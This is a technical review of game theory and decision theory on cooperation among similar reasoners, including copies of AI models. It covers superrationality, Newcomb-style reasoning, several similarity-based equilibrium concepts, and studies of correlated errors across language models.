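Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors got $43 and cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to how the others would choose. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh used his own inclination as evidence of what the others would do. He felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. Against such a group, defecting would pay about three times as much, so he defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh stopped reasoning too early, because people like him would make the same calculation.

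### The evidential and functional cases

In Newcomb's problem, a player may take or leave $1,000 that it can see. It also receives an opaque box, which contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The player's choice has no effect on the box's contents.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that each prisoner faces this same choice. Nobody has to make the prediction in advance, or at all, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the player's choice. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the player faces a replica of the problem. Lewis allows the replica player to be an atom-for-atom duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". Another person in the same position is also a replica, though usually a poor one. If each player gets a million exactly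 when the other leaves the thousand, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The standard example in this report has the same form, but defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives its partner 2.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let c be the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player does, and d the probability that the partner defects given that the player does. Cooperating then earns 2c on average, and defecting earns d + 3(1 − d), or 3 − 2d. Cooperating is better news if

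(c + d)/2 > 3/4.

Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of what a player gains by defecting to what its cooperation would give the other. If those amounts are a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, so the partner only has to be slightly more reliable than a coin toss. A Newcomb player is usually told how reliable the predictor is, whereas a prisoner has to judge how alike the two prisoners are.

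Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, was partly influenced by Hofstadter's column. A player that follows it treats its choice as the output of a computation, and picks the output that would have the best results if every system running that computation produced it. If two instances run the same computation on the same input, they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, so they cooperate.

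Functional decision theory can give a different answer from evidential decision theory when the correlation comes from something other than a shared computation. Suppose two unrelated programs both tend to cooperate when their operators write friendly prompts, and the operators tend to be friendly on the same days. A program that couldn't tell whether its own prompt was friendly might treat its cooperation as evidence that the other program will cooperate too. Under functional decision theory, this gives it no reason to cooperate, because the other program runs a different computation and would do the same thing whatever the first program chose.

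### The case for defecting

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this, and doesn't have to assume that its partner is rational.

Causal decision theory uses the same probability p that the partner cooperates for both of the player's options, because the player's act has no effect on its partner. On average, cooperating earns 2p, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. How alike the two players are affects p, but defecting earns 1 more on average whatever p is.

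Lewis shows that a prisoner's partner can serve as a replica of that prisoner. He still concludes that defecting is rational, however alike the two are and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

The obvious objection is that pairs who reason evidentially end up with 2 each, while pairs who reason causally end up with 1 each. Lewis responds in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that people who take the thousand never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it was either there or not. Similarly, a player whose copy is going to defect can get 1 or 0, but not 2.

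The economist Ken Binmore rejects the symmetry argument, calling it the "Symmetry Fallacy" in a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he compares this style of reasoning to his mother asking, when he misbehaved, what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His answer is "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behavior doesn't affect what others do, he sees no reason to care what would happen if they all did the same.

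The alleged fallacy is to infer "If I changed my choice, you would change yours" from "We will choose alike." The second claim predicts what two players will do. The first is about a situation that may never arise, and it doesn't follow from the prediction. Two good clocks both show noon, but moving the hands of one doesn't move the hands of the other. If dominance reasoning is correct, two rational players will both defect, and so will choose alike, as Hofstadter's third step requires. In his fourth step, he compares two worlds as if a player could select one of them. He admits that "take your pick" is misleading, since players who follow compelling logic aren't really picking.

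Critics also argue that the cooperative conclusion is unstable. Once a player concludes from symmetry that both will cooperate, it can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Hofstadter answers that the other player would reason the same way, so neither can get ahead. That answer will persuade only someone who already accepts that the other player's choice varies with one's own.

### What orthodox theory lets a player believe

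Orthodox game theory allows a player to believe that the other players' choices are correlated with one another. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief in which the other players take only actions that are themselves rationalizable. Bernheim and Pearce, who introduced the idea in 1984, required each player to treat its opponents' choices as independent of one another. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) studies a version without that requirement, called correlated rationalizability.

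Their example has three players. The first chooses up or down, the second chooses left or right, and the third in effect bets on what they will do. It can bet on up or on down and get 1 if it is right, or bet that the others will play either up-left or down-right and get 0.7 if they do. Suppose it thinks that these two combinations are equally likely and that nothing else will happen. The bet on the combinations is then worth 0.7, while a bet on up alone or down alone is worth 0.5. If it thinks the others choose independently, the bet on the combinations can never be its best option, because it is no more likely to win than a bet on the first player's more likely action, and its payoff is smaller.

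The third player can be in this position when the other two are instances of one model. In the market of Models P and Q, which pick option A 90% and 10% of the time respectively, a player who knows only that the other two run the same model expects them to match 82% of the time. If A means up for one of them and left for the other, the bet on the combinations is worth 0.57, which is still more than 0.5.

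Brandenburger and Friedenberg trace such correlations to the players' beliefs about one another and call them intrinsic. They note that these correlations matter once there are more than two players, because an action that no alternative dominates may then be a best reply only to a belief that the other players' actions are correlated. The bet on the combinations is one such action.

None of this makes cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma. With two players, each has only one opponent, so there are no other opponents' choices for that opponent's choice to be correlated with. In Hofstadter's game with twenty players, if k of the others cooperate, defecting pays 19 + 4k dollars and cooperating pays 3k. Defecting pays 19 + k dollars more, so it has the higher expected payoff under any belief about k, however correlated the others' choices are. In general, the correlated rationalizable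 actions are those that survive repeated deletion of strongly dominated actions, and in the prisoner's dilemma only defection survives.

The disagreement comes down to one symbol. Let a be the player's own action, b the combination of everyone else's actions, and μ the player's belief about b. An orthodox player compares its actions by

Σ μ(b) × u(a, b),

with the same μ for every a, while an evidential player uses

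Σ μ(b | a) × u(a, b).

Correlated rationalizability lets a player believe that the other players' choices depend on one another, but not that they depend on its own choice. Only the second kind of dependence can make a dominated action the better choice.

The change doesn't by itself make cooperation the right answer. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied players who leave open how others' choices might vary with their own. Such a player can safely reject an action only if its best possible payoff is below another action's worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so cooperation passes this test. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves that superrational actions always pass it in symmetric games. But defection also passes in the prisoner's dilemma,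 so an argument for cooperating has to show as well that both players will make the same move.

### Superrationality as a formal rule

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, turn Hofstadter's idea into a definition. In a game where all players have the same actions, an action a* is superrationally justifiable if

πᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ πᵢ(a, …, a) for every player i and every action a,

where πᵢ is player i's payoff. In a symmetric game this is the common-policy optimum without randomizing. The difference lies in who uses it, since here each player applies the rule separately and must have some reason to ignore every outcome in which the players differ. Tohmé and Viglizzo supply the reason by restricting which choices the players find conceivable.

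Outside symmetric games there may be no such action, even if the players' actions have the same names. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Each gets 2 at their favorite event, 1 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. No single action is best for both, and randomizing doesn't help. If both must choose boxing with the same probability, one wants that probability to be 1 and the other wants it to be 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3, which actually minimize the two payoffs, but their conclusion stands.)

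Even when a superrational solution exists, it can be worse for both players than an outcome in which they choose different actions. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an asymmetric game in which both players get 1 if they both choose b, and both get 2 if the first chooses b and the second chooses a. The superrational solution is for both to choose b, because they get nothing if they both choose a. In the anti-coordination game, both matching outcomes are solutions, although the players get nothing from either. If players may randomize, the solution is the same coin toss as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

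*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to games that are not symmetric, as long as players don't randomize and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a player at least 1, which removes the two outcomes where one player cooperates alone and gets 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. In one of Fourny's three-by-three games, the only Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, while this method leads to an outcome that gives them 6 and 8.

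At most one outcome can survive this process. If one does, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and in symmetric games it matches Hofstadter's answer. In some games, such as chicken, no outcome survives. Yielding guarantees a driver at least −1, so the crash, which is worse than that, is eliminated. Going straight then guarantees 1, and no outcome gives both drivers that much, so the remaining outcomes are eliminated too. Hofstadter's simpler rule does give an answer in chicken, which is that both drivers yield.

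### When the players really are copies

Hofstadter had to hope that his friends would reason alike, and they didn't. Two instances of one model come much closer to reasoning alike because they apply the same procedure. If that procedure is deterministic and the inputs are identical, they give the same answer, just as two correct divisions of 507 by 13 do. The procedure doesn't have to be rational, since Lewis notes that partners can also be alike because they share irrational habits.

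Two prompts that differ only in calling the reader "player 1" or "player 2" are not identical inputs, and a deterministic program can cooperate in one role and defect in the other. A player that relies on symmetry therefore assumes that the program ignores such labels.

Lewis remarks in a footnote that even evidential reasoning may favor defection if both partners tend to choose at random. An instance that knows its model's policy and samples its choice at random from it learns nothing from that choice about what its copy will do, so c and d add up to 1. Their average is then 0.5, below the 0.75 that cooperation requires.

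An instance that knows less about itself can have a stronger reason to cooperate. Suppose that A in the market of Models P and Q means cooperating, and that an instance knows its partner runs the same model but not whether that model is P or Q. Both c and d are then 0.82, so under evidential reasoning the expected payoff is 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting. If the instance learns that it is Model P, the evidential case for cooperating disappears, even though the two instances are as alike as before.

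Functional decision theory avoids this oddity if the copies' shared output is the policy itself, including its probabilities. Both copies should then always cooperate, since that is the best common policy. Hofstadter similarly argues that a player who rolls a die and then ignores an unwelcome result never really decided to abide by the die.

Knowing that two instances are exact copies doesn't settle what would happen if one of them chose differently. A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output, so supposing that it had produced another is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 were 49 rather than 39. Causal decision theorists treat the different choice like a fault in one machine, which would leave the other machine's output unchanged. Functional decision theorists suppose that the program itself gives a different answer, which would change both outputs. No fact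 about the two machines shows which supposition a player should use.

Leslie (1991) thinks that exact copies do settle the matter in favor of cooperating. He imagines a double in another half of the universe and says that if he threw a stone, his double would too. He calls this "quasi-causing", which he says is not real causation but ensures an outcome just as well. He complains that Lewis doesn't accept the force of his own points. But Lewis's argument for defecting already allows for players who are certain they will decide alike, so an exact double gives Lewis no new reason to cooperate.

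Howard rejects the objection that two copies are really one individual with no game between them, because two programs can share the routine that plays the prisoner's dilemma and differ in everything else. Copies may also have separate payoffs, as they do when they work for rival customers. If each copy instead counted both payoffs as its own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4, mutual defection 2, and the mixed outcomes 3. Cooperating would then be the dominant choice, even without an argument from symmetry. So a model that cooperates with its copy may simply care about the copy's payoff.

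Taking one's own state as evidence about a copy can also undermine cooperation. In a game that Hofstadter calls Wolf's Dilemma, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the players act independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff as long as each of the others pushes with a probability below about 11%. But a player who notices a slight doubt in itself may infer that everyone has the same doubt, which makes holding back riskier and the doubt stronger. Causal decision theorists can accept this inference because the player is learning about a state the others are already in, and the inference is safer for copies than it was for Hofstadter's friends.

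Howard describes a setting in which even a causal reasoner would cooperate, because each program can read its opponent's code before moving. A program he calls MIRROR cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector 9. Here, replacing one MIRROR with a different program changes how the other MIRRORs treat it, because they read the new code and defect. But adding a few spaces to one copy's code, and updating its record of itself to match, makes the two versions defect against each other. Howard considers it a genuine problem to find a program that cooperates with a wider range of opponents without letting others exploit it.

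## Equilibrium concepts for players that are similar but not identical

Howard's MIRROR cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but most AI agents that meet are neither exact copies nor unrelated. They may run different versions of a model, or the same model with different instructions. Most of the equilibrium concepts that theorists have proposed for such pairs drop the assumption that the other players' plans stay fixed when one player considers changing its own. One keeps that assumption but lets each player's agent see how much it differs from the other player's agent.

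### Beliefs that vary with a player's own move

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher, proposed dependency equilibrium in the 2000s. It is a probability distribution p over combinations of moves. A player judges each action by what the others tend to do when it takes that action. For every action aᵢ that player i sometimes takes and every alternative bᵢ, the distribution must satisfy

Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(a₋ᵢ | bᵢ) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

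This turns the evidential comparison into a condition that all players must meet at once. Probabilities conditional on an action are undefined if the player never takes that action. Spohn therefore treats p as the limit of distributions in which every combination of moves has at least a small probability.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with a probability close to 1 and both defect with nearly all of the remaining probability. However small that remainder is, a player who defects should expect its partner to defect too. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, as is every Nash equilibrium. There are also equilibria in between. If each player cooperates half the time and their choices match three times out of four, both actions earn 1.5 on average, so neither player has a reason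 to change.

More generally, any outcome that is at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This is because each player may believe that the others will choose their actions in that outcome if it chooses its own, and will play the Nash equilibrium if it does anything else. Mutual yielding in chicken is an example, since it gives each player 0 and the symmetric Nash equilibrium gives each −0.1.

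Dependency equilibrium is too permissive. It requires the players' beliefs to fit together, but it doesn't limit how strongly their moves may depend on each other or explain where the dependence comes from. Two unrelated programs could be in a cooperative dependency equilibrium just as easily as two copies of the same program.

Halpern and Pass give a causal reason why a partner's move might vary with a player's own. Their players are "translucent", so a player who decides to switch may reveal that decision before it moves. Suppose two players expect each other to cooperate, and each thinks that if it switched to defection, its partner would notice with probability β and defect as well. Switching then earns an expected 3(1 − β) + β = 3 − 2β. If β is at least one half, this is no better than the 2 a player earns by cooperating. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, but it requires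 some way for one player to detect the other's intention, and two instances that move at the same time without communicating have none.

### Policies that react to a difference score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adds a signal of the players' similarity to the game. Two people or firms, called principals, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before moving, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with noise, and turns it into a mixed strategy. The principals' choice of policies is itself a game, and the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that game.

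The simplest case uses the prisoner's dilemma and policies that cooperate if the score is at or below a threshold θ and defect otherwise. The score that agent i sees is

dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is noise, drawn separately for each agent. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the agents differ by ¼, so the one with the lower threshold cooperates a quarter of the time and the other cooperates half the time.

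If both principals choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. A principal who wants its agent to defect more often can lower its threshold to 1 − t, for some t up to ½, but this also makes the two policies less similar. Its agent then cooperates with probability 1 − 2t, and the other agent with probability 1 − t. The principal gains 2t from its own agent's defections and loses G × t from the other agent's, where G is what one player's cooperation is worth to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, G is 2, so the principal breaks even and mutual cooperation is barely an equilibrium. If G is greater than 2, the principal loses by lowering its threshold.

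The shape of the noise distribution also affects how often the agents cooperate. With a bell-shaped distribution and G = 2, the equilibrium thresholds must be equal and can't exceed the noise's most likely value. Half of a bell curve's probability lies on each side of that value, so the agents cooperate at most half the time. In both cases, there are also equilibria in which the agents rarely or never cooperate.

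Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable way of calculating the difference score, any outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each principal submits a policy that plays its part in the outcome when the score is 0 and punishes the other player when the score is 1. The score is 0 only if both principals have submitted the intended policies. The outcome can be unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, which gives them payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively.

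A score calculated in this way hardly measures likeness, since it treats two different policies as a perfect match and might treat two copies as different. The paper's uniqueness theorem rules out such cases with three conditions on the score:

- The score is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which principal submitted which policy.
- Copies minimize it. No other policy is more likely than an exact copy to produce a low score.
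- High scores are uninformative. Whatever strategy a principal wants its agent to play, it can find a policy that plays almost exactly that strategy and looks as different as possible from the other agent's.

The game must also be symmetric and additively decomposable, which means that each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on its own action and another that depends on its partner's. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal among the equilibria. The proof's main idea is that a player who earns less than its partner could do better by submitting a copy of the partner's policy.

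This removes a problem with other routes to cooperation, such as repeated play, where players may settle on different equilibria or on ones with unequal payoffs. But the theorem covers few games. Of the five games in the opening section, only the prisoner's dilemma is additively decomposable. In chicken, how much a driver gains or loses by going straight instead of swerving depends on what the other driver does. Payoffs can also be equal but low, as the example with bell-shaped noise shows.

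Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether simple neural networks could learn such equilibria. They built a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function. A player cooperates more the closer its function is to one fixed target, and defects more the closer it is to another. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns learning a best reply to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended up at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

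The networks failed because reacting to the score helps a network only if its partner already does so. The researchers therefore pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but cooperated less once they began training against each other. This is early evidence from small networks that the researchers had steered towards the right kind of policy. It shows that learning can preserve such cooperation, but not that cooperation would arise without that help.

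### Partners who might make the same switch

Kundu and colleagues use a simpler idea, which does change how a player reasons. When a player considers switching from a strategy s to another strategy s′, it assumes that each partner will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to s. In a symmetric game, s is a b-similarity equilibrium if

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every alternative s′,

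where bs′ + (1 − b)s is the mixture of the two strategies that the player expects from each partner. If b = 0, the partners stay with s, and the condition becomes the one for a symmetric Nash equilibrium. If b = 1, everyone switches together, and the condition becomes the one for a common-policy optimum.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability x and one considers changing to probability y. It expects its partner to cooperate with probability (1 − b)x + by. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to it and its own defection is worth 1, so its expected payoff is

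2[(1 − b)x + by] + (1 − y) = 1 + 2(1 − b)x + (2b − 1)y.

Only the last term depends on y. If b is above ½, the player does best to set y to 1 whatever x is, so always cooperating is the only equilibrium. If b is below ½, always defecting is the only equilibrium. If b is exactly ½, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium. The threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the partner gains. If the partner gained 5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to ⅕.

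Lewis's threshold for evidential reasoning in this game, an average reliability of ¾, is equivalent to this condition. The average is taken over c, the probability that the partner cooperates if the player does, and d, the probability that the partner defects if the player does. If the partner follows the player's choice with probability b and otherwise cooperates at a fixed rate, then c + d = 1 + b, so the average exceeds ¾ exactly when b exceeds ½.

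The number b is not an agreement rate, so a measured agreement of 80% is not by itself a reason to set b at 0.8. Two models that always defect agree every time, but this doesn't show that either would start cooperating if the other did.

Applying the definition to the five games in the opening section gives these equilibria for two players:

| Game | Equilibria at similarity b |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | always defect if b is below ½; always cooperate if it is above ½ |
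| Chicken | go straight with probability (1 − b) / (10(1 + b)) |
| Stag hunt | always stag at any b; always hare if b is at most ¾; stag 3 times in 4 only if b = 0 |
| Coordination | always A or always B at any b; toss a coin only if b = 0 |
| Anti-coordination | toss a coin at any b |

Similarity helps in the stag hunt and the coordination game by removing worse equilibria. It changes nothing in the anti-coordination game, where a coin toss is already both the symmetric Nash equilibrium and the best common policy.

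In chicken, the players approach the best common policy gradually as b approaches 1. Always yielding is an equilibrium only if b is exactly 1. If b is lower, a driver who starts going straight with a small probability ε expects to gain ε(1 − b) from encounters where the other driver yields and lose 10bε² from crashes. The gain is larger than the loss when ε is small enough. At b = 0.9, each driver goes straight about once in 190 encounters.

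For any symmetric game with n players and the same b between all of them, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium strategy s satisfies

u(s, …, s) ≥ u(s′, …, s′) − R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) for every alternative s′,

where R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. All n − 1 partners join a switch with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and if any of them doesn't, the player gets at most R less than if all had. At b = 0.9, two players therefore lose at most a tenth of R compared with the best common policy. For ten players, the limit is 61% of R, which guarantees very little.

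Actual results can be much better than the limit. In a public-goods game, each player can keep one unit or put it in a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. With three players, everyone contributes if b is above ½. As the group grows, this threshold rises only towards ⅔.

The exponent n − 1 comes from assuming that partners join independently. This assumption may fit poorly when a player faces many instances of one other model, since the instances might all join or all stay put. The limit would then be R(1 − b), regardless of the number of instances.

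A more basic problem is that an equilibrium may not exist when b is between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues prove this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1. A player who considers switching to paper expects to win if its partner stays with rock and to tie if its partner also switches, so its expected payoff from switching is 2(1 − b) + b, or 2 − b. This is more than 1, so always choosing rock is not an equilibrium, and neither is always choosing paper or scissors.

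Randomizing fails as well. If both players choose each action a third of the time, wins and losses cancel and ties bring the average to ⅓. A player who switches to always choosing rock still expects ⅓ if its partner keeps randomizing, but gets 1 if its partner makes the same switch. Whatever mixture the players use, at least one single action looks better. An equilibrium exists only at b = 0, where the players can randomize equally, and at b = 1, where they can settle on any one action.

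Nash's proof that equilibria exist relies on a player's payoff being linear in its own probabilities, so that a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. If the partner may change strategy when the player does, the player's probabilities affect its payoff twice, through its own move and through its partner's, and mixing two best replies can be worse than choosing either.

The traveler's dilemma has a similar gap. Two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Let b be the probability that when one seller switches price, the other makes the same switch. If both charge 2, a seller who switches to 5 earns 5b on average, so charging 2 is an equilibrium only if b is at most 2/5. At any higher common price p, a seller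 who undercuts by 1 earns (p + 1)(1 − b) + (p − 1)b on average. This equals p + 1 − 2b, which is more than p if b is below ½. No common price is stable when b is between 2/5 and ½.

Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every value of b in two-player symmetric games with either two actions or common payoffs.

### Agents that predict themselves

A player in the theories above starts with a belief about how its partner's move depends on its own, or receives a score. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that work out this dependence for themselves. A standard learning agent updates its beliefs about its environment when it observes something. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, including how it behaves and how everything else responds. It updates these beliefs using both its actions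 and its observations, so an action can be evidence about a partner. It then chooses the action with the best expected result given that evidence, as evidential decision theory recommends.

They define the functional similarity between the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes any partner, as

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ],

where w is the probability that the agent assigns before play. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. If it is zero, the agent behaves exactly like a standard one.

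In the market of Models P and Q, an instance may know that its partner runs the same model without knowing which model that is. It then assigns probability ½ to both being P and ½ to both being Q, so the ratio in the formula is ½ divided by ¼, and the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information is zero if the partner is equally likely to be either model whatever the instance is. It is also zero if the instance knows that both are P, because its own move then gives it no new information.

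Mutual information measures how closely the two are linked but not in which direction. An instance that knew its partner always ran the other model would also have one bit of mutual information, and its own cooperation would be evidence that its partner will defect. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can detect links between dissimilar policies, but they keep the name because they are mainly interested in links that come from similarity.

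One argument for beliefs that link an agent's own policy to its environment is that they improve prediction. Averaged over the universes the agent considers possible, they never give worse predictions than the same beliefs with the links removed. Another is simplicity. The theory builds on Marcus Hutter's work on ideal agents that consider every computable environment and give more probability to those with shorter descriptions. A universe with two identical agents needs only one description of an agent, so this rule favors it over a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

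In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its own actions reveal, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes remain untested. Meulemans and colleagues define these untested beliefs by adapting Spohn's method of limits. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium for the same reason as before.

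The paper's main theorem concerns repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. Embedded agents in such a game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each assigns some probability to the universe it actually inhabits and never completely rules out any history of moves. The first condition is demanding because the actual universe contains partners who are themselves reasoning about the agent. Much of the paper is devoted to constructing beliefs that meet this condition.

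In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about its payoff in the current round. Each starts with a probability α that its partner is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that its partner's policy comes from the same pool as its own but was chosen separately. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far against a partner who also defected. After a run of mutual defection, the odds that the partner is a copy are

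α / ((1 − α) × m).

The agents cooperate once these odds exceed 1, when each thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy. Kundu and colleagues' model has the same threshold of ½, but here the agents reach it through experience. If α is 20%, they defect until m falls below ¼ and cooperate from then on. But if at least a quarter of the pool would defect forever against a defector, m never falls below ¼ and they never cooperate. Two identical agents can therefore end up either cooperating or defecting, depending on what they believed before they met.

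A subjective equilibrium lets each agent have its own view of what would happen if it acted differently. In the stricter embedded equilibrium, all agents share one probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows. If the rules specify that both players are always copies, for example, a player who considers defecting must assume that its partner defects too. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who departs from its recommended action assumes that the others still follow theirs. Someone outside the game has to supply the embedded equilibrium's distribution, so the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

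The subjective version has a more serious weakness outside repeated games with known payoffs. If agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent may be convinced that any change in its behavior would lead to disaster, and because it never changes, it never learns otherwise. The same problem affects standard agents, so it doesn't come from linking an agent's beliefs about itself and others. But the concept isn't much use for prediction unless the agents explore or something else restricts their beliefs.

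*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI agents. Like embedded agents, these models predict both their own next actions and what they will observe. An agent first infers whether its partner behaves similarly, then treats its own deliberation as evidence of what a similar partner will decide. The paper proposes describing such agents with embedded equilibrium instead of Nash equilibrium, and supports this with experiments on social dilemmas.

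### What players must know, and what the theories claim

Dependency equilibrium requires the most knowledge, since a player must know how likely each of its partner's moves is given each of its own. Kundu and colleagues reduce this to one number per partner, but someone has to supply it. A difference score is also a single number and can be noisy, but it must come from the policies the players actually use. Embedded agents don't need to be given a number, but their conclusions depend on their initial beliefs and on how much of their partner's behavior they have seen.

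The theories disagree even about two exact copies of a deterministic program in the prisoner's dilemma. With b = 1, the only b-similarity equilibrium is mutual cooperation, but setting b to 1 assumes that if one player switched actions, the other would too. Dependency equilibrium also allows mutual defection. With a difference score, the outcome depends on the policy the principals submitted. Embedded agents may defect forever if they start with too little confidence that they are copies.

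Kundu and colleagues present their concept as describing how language models decide. They don't expect to settle whether an ideal agent should decide that way, and they note that a causal decision theorist who regards b as a mere correlation would defect however high b was. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Spohn argued that dependency equilibria describe people's behavior better and are also rational, on a theory that allows causal links between players' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues likewise defend evidential reasoning as rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts, and their 2026 paper also uses the theory to explain what models do.

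Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking which policies principals should submit rather than how an agent should reason once it is playing. A causal decision theorist can accept their cooperative equilibria, because a principal who submits a different policy changes the score the other agent sees.

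## How alike the answers and errors of language models are

Most of the theories above require a measure of how similar two players are. Researchers have measured similarity mainly on exams, forecasts, estimates and writing prompts, where each model answers alone and gains nothing by matching or differing from another. Many of these measurements cover only errors, because two models that both answer correctly will agree even if they have nothing else in common.

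### Agreement beyond getting the answer right

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right, and so give the same answer, on about 81% of the questions. One way to compare their errors is to count only the questions that both get wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree on a third of those questions.

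Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public collections of exam results. In Stanford's Helm collection, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. In a collection from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The rate there was 42%, while random choice would give 13%. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

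Some pairs were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the test questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Using both models would therefore have added very little variety. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and correct for accuracy instead. Their measure, called CAPA, is

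κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the agreement rate defined earlier, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities p and p′, and each question has k options, it is

p × p′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′) / (k − 1).

If two models each put 70% probability on the correct one of four options, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would. An older measure, error consistency, compares only which questions each model gets right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

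### Forecasts, and what three models are worth

When answers are numbers, researchers can correlate the errors themselves. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on the forecasting website Metaculus. All the outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

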